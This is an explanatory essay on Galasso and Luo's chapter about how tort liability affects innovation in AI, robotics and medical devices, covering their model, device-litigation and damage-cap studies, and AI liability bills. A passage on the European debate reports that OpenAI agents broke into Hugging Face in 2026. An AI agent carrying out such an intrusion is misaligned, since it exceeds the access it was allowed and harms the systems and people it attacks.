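# Galasso and Luo on tort liability, AI innovation and investment in safety

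## The question, the chapter and its model

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused to others. It is meant to deter people from injuring others and to compensate the injured. The sums can be very large. General Motors, for example, paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths. Costs of that size may also influence which products firms try to develop. *Punishing Robots* (2019), by Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School, is a book chapter about that influence on artificial intelligence and robotics. It draws mostly on evidence from medical devices.

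The relevant branches of tort law are product liability, which makes sellers pay for harm done by defective products, and malpractice liability, which makes professionals, in this case physicians, pay for harm done by their negligence. AI may move liability for accidents from one kind of defendant to another. When a person drives the car, litigation after a crash centres on the driver. Galasso and Luo expect it to shift towards the manufacturer as cars begin to drive themselves, with similar shifts in robot-assisted surgery and in robots that help the elderly. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that recommended EU-wide rules on liability for the actions of robots.

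Lawyers also distinguish negligence from strict liability. Under negligence, a seller pays only if the product was less safe than it reasonably should have been. Under strict liability, the seller pays for the injuries the product causes, however careful it was. The American rule called "strict products liability" is not fully strict, as the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld explains in *Products Liability* (1997), because the injured person must still show a defect. If a single item left the factory with a cracked part, the seller pays even if its quality control was the best available. If the complaint is about the design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at reasonable cost, which is much like the test for negligence. A court's mistake about a design is also more expensive than a mistake about a single item, because it can expose the seller to claims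 over the entire product line.

### The origin of the chapter

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto on September 13–14, 2017. In their invitation, the organisers compared the moment to 1995, just before the internet began to transform industries, and asked 30 leading economists to set out a research agenda for the next 20 years. The University of Chicago Press published the resulting book, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, in May 2019, with "Punishing Robots" as chapter 20 (pages 493–504). The chapter was probably not presented in Toronto. The conference programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists no talk by Galasso and Luo, and the editors, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, say in their *Introduction* that the book includes a few papers that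 were not presented at the conference.

The chapter is short and has three parts: a simple mathematical model, a review of the few studies that test the link between liability and innovation on large samples, and a set of questions about AI. The questions cover the split of liability between producers and consumers, federal regulation, component suppliers, market structure, litigation and intellectual property. Galasso and Luo reason from older technologies, with no data on AI itself, and present the result as a research agenda.

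### The view that liability chills innovation

Galasso and Luo set out to test the old view that fear of liability reduces innovation. Its proponents call this a chilling effect and argue that if damages awards are high, firms will avoid new and riskier technologies even where these are better than the customary ones. The business scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation", and he called for a systematic overhaul. Peter Huber made a similar case in *Liability* (1989).

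Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, described a precise mechanism behind the worry. Courts judge a defendant's conduct largely against custom, the precautions and designs usual in the trade, so anyone who departs from custom runs a higher legal risk. Their example is a physician, Jane, who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of accident victims. Her method leaves 2 percent of patients with permanent spinal damage, while the customary one injures 5 percent and costs the same. Doctors who keep to the customary method may well defeat every lawsuit, while those who adopt Jane's may have to compensate every patient for whom it fails. If Jane foresees this, she may not bother to invent her method. Parchomovsky and Stein conclude that custom taxes innovators and subsidises those who copy conventional technology. It also pushes research towards small improvements on what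 already exists.

Not all lawyers agree that liability chills innovation. *Torts v. Technology* (2016), a law review article, argued that American tort law accommodates disruptive innovation, for instance by letting firms avoid potentially ruinous liability for risks that nobody could have known about. But in their research brief *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) still described the chilling view as a common belief in policy circles, and added that advances in AI had drawn more attention to it.

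For a long time there was little evidence to settle the matter. *The Liability Maze* (Huber and Litan, 1991) brought together experts on five sectors where liability seemed to matter most: private aircraft, cars, chemicals, pharmaceuticals and medicine. The experts worked mostly from surveys and case histories and did not agree, though they all complained about missing data. Doug Bandow, who reviewed the book in the Foundation for Economic Education's *Book Review* (1992), concluded that modest liability seemed to encourage innovation and heavy liability to depress it, most clearly in light aircraft, where one contributor put the liability charge at $70,000 to $100,000 a plane. Another contributor found "virtually no solid data" on how litigation affected drug safety.

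Anecdotes filled the gap, and Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, warned against making policy from them. Stories of doctors besieged by frivolous suits, for example, are hard to reconcile with research in which only one malpractice injury in ten led to a lawsuit. Surveys of firms gave mixed results. Geistfeld considers the most reliable to be a 1987 set of interviews with 101 senior executives at the largest American public companies. About 20 percent of the companies had decided against introducing new products, but over half had added safety features because of liability concerns, a response that a theory predicting only chilling effects cannot explain.

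### The model

Galasso and Luo describe any technology, i, by two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, b_i, is the profit that the firm expects from building the technology into its product, before any liability. The second, r_i, is the probability that use of the product will injure someone. To these they add H, the expected liability cost: what an injury costs the firm on average, allowing for the chance that the victim never sues. If one injury in ten led to a lawsuit and each lawsuit cost the firm 10, H would be 1. Even a fully insured firm has an H above zero, because lawsuits take up employees' time and damage its reputation. The firm's expected profit from technology i is therefore

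π_i = b_i − r_i·H

The firm already sells a product based on an old technology, O, and considers developing a new one, N. It chooses an innovation intensity x, which is the probability that the research succeeds, and pays x²/2 for it. Because of the square, success becomes more and more expensive to buy: raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 costs 0.015, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 0.085. With probability x the firm will earn π_N, and with probability 1 − x it will go on earning π_O, so it picks the x that maximises

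x·π_N + (1 − x)·π_O − x²/2

A small increase in x brings in π_N − π_O for each unit of added probability and raises the research bill at the rate x. The firm stops where the two are equal, at x* = π_N − π_O. Putting in the two profits gives

x* = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)·H

If the right-hand side is negative, the firm does no research. The first bracket is the new technology's commercial advantage, and the second is its safety advantage, which H converts into money. More liability, meaning a higher H, therefore raises x* if the new technology is safer than the old one and lowers x* if it is riskier.

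Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old technology has b = 0.5 and r = 0.2. A risky new technology has b = 0.8 and r = 0.4, so it is much more profitable and twice as dangerous. A safer new technology has b = 0.55 and r = 0.1.

| H | Profit, old | Profit, risky | x* for risky | Profit, safer | x* for safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
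| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Higher liability makes all three products less profitable, including the safer one. Research into the safer product still grows, because the old product loses profit twice as fast. The simple argument that liability chills innovation leaves out the fact that liability is also a cost of continuing to sell the existing product.

The second result is that a firm starts research only if b_N − b_O is greater than (r_N − r_O)·H. In the table, the risky project is no longer worth researching once H reaches 1.5. If its profit were 1.0 instead of 0.8, that threshold would be 2.5, and if its profit were 0.6, the threshold would be 0.5. Moderate changes in liability therefore determine whether firms pursue projects that promise a modest gain, while very profitable projects go ahead unless they are extremely dangerous. Liability can also make a project worth starting.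 A technology with b = 0.4 and r = 0.1 earns less than the old product before liability, so no firm would develop it for its profits alone, but it becomes worth some research once H passes 1.

The effect on total innovation depends on which ideas are available. Suppose one firm has the risky project in the table and another has the safer one. Their combined intensity falls from 0.30 to 0.25 to 0.20 as H rises. A count of inventions would show a chilling effect, even though research into the safer technology had doubled. With two safer projects for every risky one, the total would stay at 0.40. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, reached a similar result for physicians, who buy medical technology and face malpractice claims when it fails. Lowering physicians' liability can raise or reduce innovation, depending on the characteristics of the technology. Theory alone cannot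 determine the direction of the effect, so data are needed.

### What the model leaves out

In Galasso and Luo's model, a firm can improve safety only by choosing a less risky technology. A robot maker could not slow down the arm of the robot it already sells, or test it for another six months; it could only try to invent a different robot. Economists usually treat safety as something a firm can buy in any amount. In the standard version that Geistfeld sets out, a firm spends s on safety for each unit it sells, and the risk r(s) falls as s rises, though by less and less. An injury causes a loss L, and p stands for the unit's other costs, so the full cost of a unit is p + s + r(s)·L. The best level of safety is the one at which the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected harm.

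The two models also measure different losses. L is the harm to the person injured, whereas H is the cost to the firm. H can be far below L if most victims never sue, or above it if a lawsuit ruins the firm's reputation. Even if H equaled L, the model would not measure overall welfare, because b is the firm's profit and leaves out what buyers gain beyond the price they pay. Galasso and Luo expressly set aside questions of overall welfare. Their model predicts the direction of research but cannot identify the best level of liability.

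After the research, the expected risk of injury is r_O + x*·(r_N − r_O). As H rises across the table, that risk falls from 0.24 to 0.20 for the firm with the risky project, and from 0.19 to 0.18 for the firm with the safer one. It also falls for any other pair of technologies with different risks, as long as some research is going on. Judged by injuries alone, more liability would therefore always be better, but this is clearly no guide to policy because it ignores the benefits a riskier product might have brought. Judging by innovation alone is no better. Geistfeld notes that a fall in innovation may itself be a gain if it happens because prices have come to include the cost of accidents and consumers buy less as a result.

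Another simplification bears directly on the chilling view. The model has a single H for old and new technologies, while Parchomovsky and Stein's whole complaint is that courts treat the two differently. Giving each technology its own liability cost changes the formula to

x* = (b_N − b_O) + r_O·H_O − r_N·H_N

Jane's method has r_N = 0.02 against r_O = 0.05, and the two methods are otherwise equal. With a single H, x* is 0.03·H, and liability encourages her research. If doctors who follow custom win all their cases, H_O is zero and x* is −0.02·H_N, so she does no research into a treatment that would have cut injuries by more than half. Galasso and Luo cite this essay among the statements of the chilling view, but their model does not include the essay's mechanism. Their claim that liability favours safer technology therefore needs the further condition that courts also hold the makers and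 users of the old technology liable.

H is also an average, so the firm in the model treats a certain cost of 1 the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 100. Porter faulted American liability for being both extreme and uncertain, but only the first can have any effect in the model. Geistfeld reports survey evidence that insurers charge extra when they cannot judge how likely or how large a loss will be, which suggests that uncertainty itself adds to the cost. The model also omits insurance, contracts between firms, and the possibility that a firm is too poor to pay. Galasso and Luo leave insurance and contracts to future work because they probably matter less while AI is new and insurers have little information about it.

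Later theorists have taken up some questions the chapter set aside. In *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, Langlais and Li (2024) model a monopolist that invests in research on robots that can run autonomously or under a human driver and may injure third parties. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi recommend a rule under which operators and victims are responsible for their own negligence and manufacturers for the remaining accidents, so that manufacturers have a reason to invest the right amount in safer robots.

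### Measuring the effect

Testing any of this requires a measure of innovation. Research spending is one, but it measures effort rather than results. Galasso and Luo mostly count patents. For their 2017 study, as they explain in the Cato Institute's *Tort Reform and Innovation*, they assigned each patent to a US state by the inventor's address and to a year by the application date. This let them compare states whose laws on damages had changed with states where they had not. They used the patent office's technology classes to identify patents for medical instruments.

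Patent counts are convenient because the records cover the whole country and go back decades, but they leave out inventions that firms keep secret. They also give a trivial patent the same weight as an important one unless the researcher adjusts for quality, and they do not show whether an invention makes anything safer. The most serious gap for this subject, which Parchomovsky and Stein pointed out, is that the risk of a lawsuit comes from selling an invention rather than patenting it. A firm that fears liability may therefore finish its research, patent the result and never sell it. Applications for product approval, which makers of drugs and high-risk medical devices must file before they can sell, measure innovation closer to the market. The choice of measure can change the result, as in a later study of lawsuits against device makers, where Galasso and Luo found that the number of new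 products fell but patenting did not slow.

Patenting rises and falls for many reasons besides liability, so a change in patenting can't simply be attributed to liability. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Suppose that patents for one kind of device fall from 100 a year to 90 after its makers' legal risk goes up, while patents for other devices rise from 100 to 120. A before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 10 patents a year, but difference-in-differences gives a loss of 30, because it assumes that patents for the first kind of device would otherwise also have risen by 20.

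The method depends on that assumption, which researchers cannot test directly because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. They can check whether the two groups moved together beforehand. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses the method to compare medical implants with other medical devices after legal risk rose for the implant makers' suppliers. Patenting in the two groups had grown in parallel until then. Even so, the estimated loss will be too large if firms respond to the new risk by moving their researchers from implants to other devices, because the event under study then makes the comparison group grow.

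## Liability of the producer: expected costs, lawsuits and federal approval

### Expected liability and research spending

The amount a firm spends on liability insurance roughly reflects what it expects lawsuits to cost. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared these insurance costs with research spending at large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. At low and moderate liability costs, firms that faced higher costs did more research relative to their size. At the sample's average, liability costs raised research intensity by 15 percent. The relationship turned negative only where liability costs were very high, although Geistfeld notes that ten industry groups were at or near that point in the mid-1980s.

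The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production processes, as one would expect if liability caused it. American courts were increasingly holding sellers liable for defective designs, which a more efficient factory would not fix.

Under the chapter's formula, more liability always moves innovation intensity, x*, in the same direction for any given project. But x* can have a turning point if the firm is also free to stop selling. For the safer replacement in the earlier table, x* rises from 0.05 to 0.30 as H rises from 0 to 2.5. At 2.5 the old product stops making money and the firm drops it. From then on, liability only reduces the replacement's profit, and x* falls until it reaches zero at H = 5.5. This agrees with Geistfeld's account, in which very high liability reduces innovation by making new products unprofitable.

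A correlation of this kind is weak evidence that liability causes research, because the causation may run the other way. New products have unfamiliar hazards, so doing a lot of research may raise a firm's premiums. Geistfeld reports that firms with new products do have higher liability insurance costs. A growing market could also raise both premiums and research spending, by giving a firm more customers who might sue and more reason to invest. Some two decades later, Viscusi conceded in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that "sorting out causality remains difficult".

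Viscusi also reads the results more pessimistically than Galasso and Luo, who present them as evidence against the chilling view. He stresses the high end, where firms withdraw products or never introduce them, and he doubts that the extra safety at the low end is always worth its price to buyers. He cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked caps on noneconomic damages and product liability reforms to lower accidental death rates outside traffic. They estimated that tort reform led to a net 24,000 fewer deaths between 1981 and 2000. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that more liability means safer products. But Geistfeld's criticism of older studies of this type also applies here, because general accident figures do not separate injuries caused by defective products from other injuries.

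### Lawsuits against device makers

Lawsuits are easier to date than expectations, so a researcher can compare the same firm before, during and after one. Galasso and Luo did this for 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, in a study released as a working paper in 2024 and published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026. They looked at multidistrict litigation, in which American federal courts bring similar cases from around the country before one judge. Sixteen of the firms faced such proceedings, which included 215,483 individual cases in total.

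They measured innovation by applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator that reviews medical devices before they go on sale. In product categories where a firm faced litigation at some point, its chance of filing at least one application was 37 percent in a year without litigation. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, that yearly chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent.

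The defendants did not file fewer applications in other categories, even closely related ones, and they kept patenting. Rivals that sold the same type of device also filed fewer applications, but their decline was half as large as the defendants'. Ball and colleagues (2019) found that rivals gain when a competitor recalls a product, but a mass lawsuit also creates doubt about what courts and regulators will require of everyone who makes that type of device.

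In both long and short cases, defendants' applications for federal approval dropped soon after the case began, stayed low, and returned to their old level around the second year after it ended. Even defendants in the longest cases seem to have waited until the end to start filing again, which suggests that they didn't only need time to design something safer. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that one reason to wait is that a redesign can serve as evidence that the original was defective. The outcome of the case made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the proceedings themselves hold back new products, whatever the firm ends up paying.

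Devices that the defendants introduced during and after litigation had fewer reported problems, and deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of those problems. This evidence is weaker than the rest because Galasso and Luo had no figures on how often doctors used each device. Reports could have fallen because fewer patients were treated with the devices, and doctors may have avoided using devices of the disputed type on their sickest patients. Patents give some independent support. During litigation, firms were more likely to take out patents that mentioned safety or failures in the title or abstract, and such patents made up a larger share of their total. Both measures fell back after litigation ended.

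### Two natural experiments

Lawsuits are not random, so something else may explain both the lawsuits and the decline in new products. Bad press about a device, for example, could both attract lawyers and put off buyers. When Galasso and Luo compared the litigated devices only with the same firm's most similar devices in the same year, the estimated decline was half as large and only marginally significant. They therefore looked for events that changed the risk of a lawsuit for reasons unrelated to a firm's plans for new products.

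The FDA normally publishes accident reports on medical devices in a searchable database, which plaintiffs' lawyers comb for potential cases. From 1999 to 2019, however, it let the makers of some devices file quarterly summaries instead, which it did not release until journalists had exposed the programme. By then the summaries covered 5.8 million reports in 102 product categories. Public reports made lawsuits more likely but hidden ones had no effect, so devices with the same number of known problems faced different legal risks. Firms introduced more new products where hidden reporting kept lawsuits down.

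Firms could choose whether to use the programme, and FDA guidelines excluded deaths and some serious injuries from it, so devices with many hidden reports may also be less dangerous. Galasso and Luo repeated the test using whether a firm was likely to have known about the programme, rather than whether it had used it, and again found that litigation reduced the number of new products.

The second event was the US Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which concerned federal preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. The FDA puts the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, through premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Makers of most other devices use an easier process, in which they only have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Court held that patients could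 not sue under state law over aspects of a device that the FDA had examined in premarket approval, typically its design. The ruling did not protect makers that had used the easier process.

After 2008, lawsuits against the fully reviewed devices fell compared with lawsuits against high-risk devices that had taken the easier route. Galasso and Luo used that fall to isolate the effect of litigation and again found that lawsuits reduce the number of new products. In both experiments the estimated effect was larger than in the original comparison, so the 40 percent figure is probably not an exaggeration.

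*Riegel* also changed what firms could expect before any lawsuit. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) found that device approvals in high-risk categories then rose relative to those in low-risk categories. Fear of lawsuits had apparently been holding back some high-risk devices, a chilling effect of the kind Porter and Huber described. Galasso and Luo conclude from their own review that American product liability does not substantially chill investment in innovation, and they cite two studies in which higher expected liability is associated with more research or patenting. For the riskiest products, however, the response to *Riegel* suggests that liability does have a chilling effect, as their model would predict. The rise in approvals does not show whether patients were better off, since a high-risk category can contain both devices that save lives and devices that should never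 have reached the market.

### Expected liability and a lawsuit under way

In Viscusi and Moore's data, higher expected liability was mostly associated with more research, while in the device study actual lawsuits were associated with fewer new products. These findings are compatible because the firm faces a different decision in each case. Before any lawsuit, it can reduce future claims by designing a safer product. Once patients have sued, their claims concern devices already in use, and a new design cannot undo those injuries. A lawsuit also takes management time and money, and the firm may not know what standard a new device must meet until the court rules or the parties settle.

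A defendant has some reasons to release a safer product quickly, since selling the old one adds to its liabilities and buyers who have heard about the case may pay more for a safer one. In the device industry, the reasons to wait were evidently stronger. Galasso and Luo point out that lawsuits have to cost defendants something, or the threat of one would not encourage anybody to take care beforehand. Their results are reassuring about this cost, because the defendants continued with research and with their other products.

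However, all 45 firms were leaders in their industry, and people who work there told Galasso and Luo that many large corporations divide staff and money between divisions. A robotics start-up with a single product has no other category to turn to. Galasso and Luo warn in the chapter that insurance premiums could be high enough to keep small firms out of the market.

### Federal approval in place of state lawsuits

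Galasso and Luo consider whether AI should have a system like the FDA's, in which a federal agency sets safety standards and approved products are exempt from state liability claims under certain conditions. Firms would know the standard before building a product, instead of learning it from a jury after an accident, and greater certainty generally encourages investment in research. Uniform rules could also speed up testing. In September 2017, fewer than half of US states explicitly allowed any testing of self-driving cars, and those that did had different restrictions.

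The disadvantage is a loss of flexibility. Early in the life of a technology, an agency may know too little to write good standards, and standards that are hard to change can push research in the wrong direction. In 2017, for example, state regulators disagreed about whether to allow cars without steering wheels or brake pedals on public roads. A federal rule requiring both would have ended the disagreement, but it would have discouraged anyone from designing a car that needs no driver. Galasso and Luo cite a general analysis by Louis Kaplow (1992), in which the choice depends partly on how often accidents happen and how much they differ. Working out a rule in advance is more worthwhile if the same accident is likely to happen many times than if accidents are rare and varied.

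*Riegel* tied immunity to a thorough review of the particular medical device, so courts would have much less reason to grant immunity if an agency only checked whether a new AI system resembled an approved one. Approved products also keep changing. Between 1995 and 2020, the FDA recorded 888 original applications for premarket approval and 38,289 supplementary ones, for things like changes to a device's design or production. Makers update AI software far more often than pacemakers are redesigned, so under an approval system, regulators would have to decide which updates need a new review.

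In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill of this type for autonomous vehicles, with bipartisan support, but the Senate never passed it. By contrast, none of the three major bills on the most capable AI models described in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, would override stronger state laws. One of them, the SAFE AI Act discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These bills would give developers a federal regulator but not the uniform rules that Galasso and Luo count among the benefits of having one.

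### Recorded data and settlement

If new products return only when a case ends, faster settlement would help innovation considerably. The chapter argues earlier that slow disputes would delay the spread of AI, and that machines that record what they do might help. Settlement talks often fail because each side knows things the other does not. A log of what a car's sensors detected and who was in control would leave the two sides less to argue about. Manufacturers may choose to build in recording that makes cases easier to settle, and where they lack the incentive, the law could require it.

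Much would depend on whether courts can interpret the data, whether firms are willing to share it, and whether the law prevents tampering. Galasso and Luo also acknowledge that AI cases could be harder to settle than others, because the technology is complex and people and machines may share control.

A manufacturer with good records might settle each claim sooner but face more claims, because the FDA's hidden reports suggest that public accident information helps lawyers find cases. The manufacturer would then have less reason to record data than the theory of settlement implies, and the case for a legal requirement would be stronger.

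### Models of producer liability for AI

In the chapter's model, more liability always favours the safer technology, but in two later models liability on producers can hold it back. One is by Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022), whose argument Galasso and Luo summarise. Under strict rules, a firm launches its product later and sells fewer units, so it has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety feature costs $1 million to develop and saves $100 in expected liability on each car. With sales of 12,000 cars, the firm saves $1.2 million and develops the feature. If stricter liability doubles the saving per car but cuts sales to 4,000, the total saving is $800,000 and the firm does not develop the feature.

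Langlais and Li reach a similar conclusion by a different route. In their model the manufacturer's research makes it more likely that conditions will allow a robot to run by itself. When it does, the manufacturer has to prevent accidents, for instance by keeping the software up to date. When it does not, the user has to drive carefully. Langlais and Li assume that accidents cost less in the autonomous mode, counting both precautions and harm. The manufacturer's gain from a little more research is then

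Q × [(1 − v) + (C_H − C_M)]

where Q is the number of robots sold. Every user gets a benefit of 1 from the autonomous mode, and the least eager buyer gets v from driving the robot, so 1 − v is what that buyer gains from autonomy. C_H is what the user spends on care and damages when driving. C_M is what the manufacturer spends on maintenance and damages when the robot runs by itself.

Strict liability adds damages to C_M even when the manufacturer has taken proper precautions, which makes the bracket smaller. It also raises the price of the robot, so Q falls. Negligence for manufacturers therefore leads to more robots and more research than strict liability does, whichever rule applies to users. This looks like the opposite of Galasso and Luo's result, because here stricter liability discourages the safer technology. The manufacturer pays only for accidents in the autonomous mode, so its research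 makes it liable for some accidents that would have been the driver's responsibility. As with Jane's treatment, the safer technology is at a disadvantage when its developer is liable for the new technology but not for the old one.

Strict liability for users raises C_H, which makes autonomy more valuable, but it also discourages people from buying. Langlais and Li find that it reduces both sales and research when the market is small and increases them when the market is large.

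Under negligence, the price of a robot leaves out the harm that happens despite due care, so the firm may sell too many robots and do too much research. No combination of rules is best overall. Both the manufacturer and the users take the right precautions under either rule, but only if courts can see exactly what happened and set the standard of care perfectly.

Langlais and Li describe actual law as less clear-cut. A known limitation of the software may not be enough to put the manufacturer at fault, and the robot may make decisions too quickly for the user to follow. A victim could then have no one to recover damages from.

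### The dispute in Europe

The European Commission proposed two directives in 2022 to address this problem. One revised the Product Liability Directive, which now covers software. Galasso and Luo note that businesses mainly objected that it could harm innovation and Europe's competitiveness. The Commission withdrew the other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

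Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament returned to the question in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted AI firms to be liable for harm, as the makers of other products are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative", and she asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

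The comparison with a phone charger works best for familiar defects. Manufacturers know how to make a charger that does not explode, so liability mainly removes bad chargers from the market. The developer of a new AI system may not know what a safe design would look like, so Dawid and Muehlheusser's concern about delayed entry matters more there.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. She treated regulation as a substitute for further liability, much as the Supreme Court did in *Riegel*. But the Court removed liability only for devices that had already gone through the FDA's most demanding review.

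## Liability of the user: how it shapes demand for safer technology

When a product injures someone, the victim may sue the person using it as well as the company that made it. A surgeon can face a malpractice claim over an operation, and a driver can be liable for a crash. Users who worry about such claims will pay more for technology that protects them, which gives manufacturers a reason to develop it even if nobody would sue the manufacturers. Galasso and Luo call this the demand channel.

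For some inventions, user liability is probably the only important way that liability encourages their development. One example is a tool that helps a surgeon deliver a baby whose head is wedged in the mother's pelvis. Patients have little reason to sue the tool's maker, so product liability does little to encourage its development, but an obstetrician who fears a malpractice claim may want one badly.

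### The physician's choice

Galasso and Luo's 2017 study of damage caps, *Tort Reform and Innovation*, applies their model to a physician. The expected benefit to the patient is b, the risk of a bad outcome is r, and the physician's average loss from malpractice claims after a bad outcome is H. As with firms, insurance does not reduce H to zero, since the average American physician spends 50.7 months, about 11 percent of a forty-year career, with an open malpractice claim.

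The physician values a technology at b − r·H and adopts the new one if

b_N ≥ b_O + (r_N − r_O)·H

A riskier technology therefore has to offer the patient more than current practice does, while a safer one can offer somewhat less. An inventor can charge at most the difference in value between the new technology and current practice. Suppose a monitoring device brings the patient no extra benefit but cuts the risk from 0.8 to 0.3. If H is 0.4, the physician will pay up to 0.20 for it. If a new law halves H, the device is worth only 0.10, and the inventor's incentive to develop it also halves.

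As in the basic model, lower liability hurts safer inventions and helps riskier ones. To see which effect is larger, Galasso and Luo assume that new ideas have values of b_N and r_N drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, so that every combination is equally likely. The share of ideas worth adopting is then

1 − b_O − H·(½ − r_O)

The table shows this calculation for b_O = 0.5. The last column gives the average innovation intensity over all ideas, counting those that no physician would buy as zero.

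| Risk of current practice, r_O | H | Share worth adopting | Average innovation intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

If current practice is risky, most new ideas are safer, and fear of lawsuits increases demand for them, so halving H reduces innovation. If current practice is already safe, most new ideas are riskier, and halving H increases innovation. Research changes by a larger percentage than adoption because H also affects the price of devices that physicians would buy anyway.

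The ½ in the formula is the average risk of a new idea. If new ideas in some field had an average risk of 0.9, lower liability would encourage adoption even where current practice had a risk of 0.8. The model's testable prediction is that limits on malpractice liability are more likely to reduce innovation in fields where claims are common.

### Damage caps and medical device patents

Galasso and Luo tested this with state laws that cap awards for noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced or removed such caps, some more than once. Inventors in a state applied for about 14 percent fewer medical device patents when a cap was in force. The median state without a cap had 28 such patents a year, so this amounts to about four fewer. The chapter gives the fall as 15 percent, probably because the estimate is −0.15 on a logarithmic scale, which converts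 to 14 percent.

The pattern across specialties fits the model. Patents fell by about 17 percent in surgery and orthopaedics, where about one doctor in five faces a claim each year, but did not change significantly in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3 percent do. As a placebo test, Galasso and Luo repeated the analysis for nonmedical measuring and testing instruments, which malpractice law should not affect, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that the states with caps were just becoming less inventive in general. Conversely, after Texas and Ohio removed their caps, their inventors produced roughly 48 and 63 more medical device patents a year, respectively, than predicted from a weighted mix of other states.

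It is harder to show that the effect came through users, because most of the caps applied to all injury claims and so may have lowered the liability of device makers too. Galasso and Luo reply that federal law already shielded makers from state claims, but *Riegel* later confirmed that protection only for devices that had gone through premarket approval. Better evidence is that the fall in patents was concentrated among inventors in states with caps, since a company that sells devices nationwide gains little protection from a cap in its home state.

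This result is also hard to explain through the demand channel, because a national manufacturer should respond to weaker demand wherever it arises. Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors invent many devices themselves. About a fifth of the medical device patents from 1990 to 1996 listed a physician as an inventor. Caps had twice as large an effect on those patents as on the others, for which the effect was not statistically significant. Part of the demand channel may therefore be doctors solving problems from their own practice. In the chapter, Galasso and Luo expect something similar with AI. They suggest that hospitals that are liable for accidents with surgical robots may redesign their operating rooms or reorganise training and work schedules.

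It is less clear whether patients lost anything. Galasso and Luo divided the patents into five groups by how often later patents cited them. Caps had no significant effect on the least and most cited groups, and the largest fall was in the second most cited group. They conclude that the welfare loss is less worrying than the total suggests, because the number of patents with the highest impact did not decline.

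That is only partly reassuring, because the model implies that, among the most beneficial technologies, caps discourage the safer ones and encourage the riskier ones. The total could therefore stay the same while the mix became more dangerous. Citations also measure influence on other inventors, and a simple monitor that prevents many injuries might attract few of them. But some of the missing devices may have protected doctors more than patients. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that tort reforms reduced spending on elderly heart patients by 5 to 9 percent without substantial effects on deaths or complications. Galasso and Luo did not try to estimate the overall effect on welfare.

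### The CT scanner accidents

The damage-cap study counted all medical device patents and inferred that the missing ones were for safer technology. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2019), Galasso and Luo counted safety patents directly. They studied computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-ray images taken from many angles. A sharper picture required more radiation with the method manufacturers then used to construct the images.

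In October 2009 it emerged that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The hospital had changed a scanner's settings to get a better view of blood flow in the brain. Over the next two years the *New York Times* ran more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation.

Galasso and Luo compared eight patent categories that dealt with radiation safety with 132 that covered other features of the same kinds of equipment. After the accidents, patenting in the safety categories was about 110 percent higher than if it had followed the trend in the others. This estimate may be too high, because manufacturers could have moved engineers from image quality to safety, which would have reduced patenting in the comparison categories. When Galasso and Luo used other medical devices as the comparison, most of their estimates were between 56 and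 87 percent. The strictest version, which left out every firm that patented in both groups, gave 36 percent. The evidence strongly supports an increase in safety patenting, though the size of the increase remains uncertain.

Some of the new safety features were simple, such as dose displays and alarms. Others relied on iterative reconstruction, which starts from a guess at the image and improves it step by step, and can reduce the dose by up to 90 percent. Manufacturers had known of this method since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took 45 minutes to produce one image slice, while the usual method took 30 seconds. It was still slower on modern computers, and by one estimate radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to how its images looked. In the model's terms, buyers accepted a lower b in return for a lower r.

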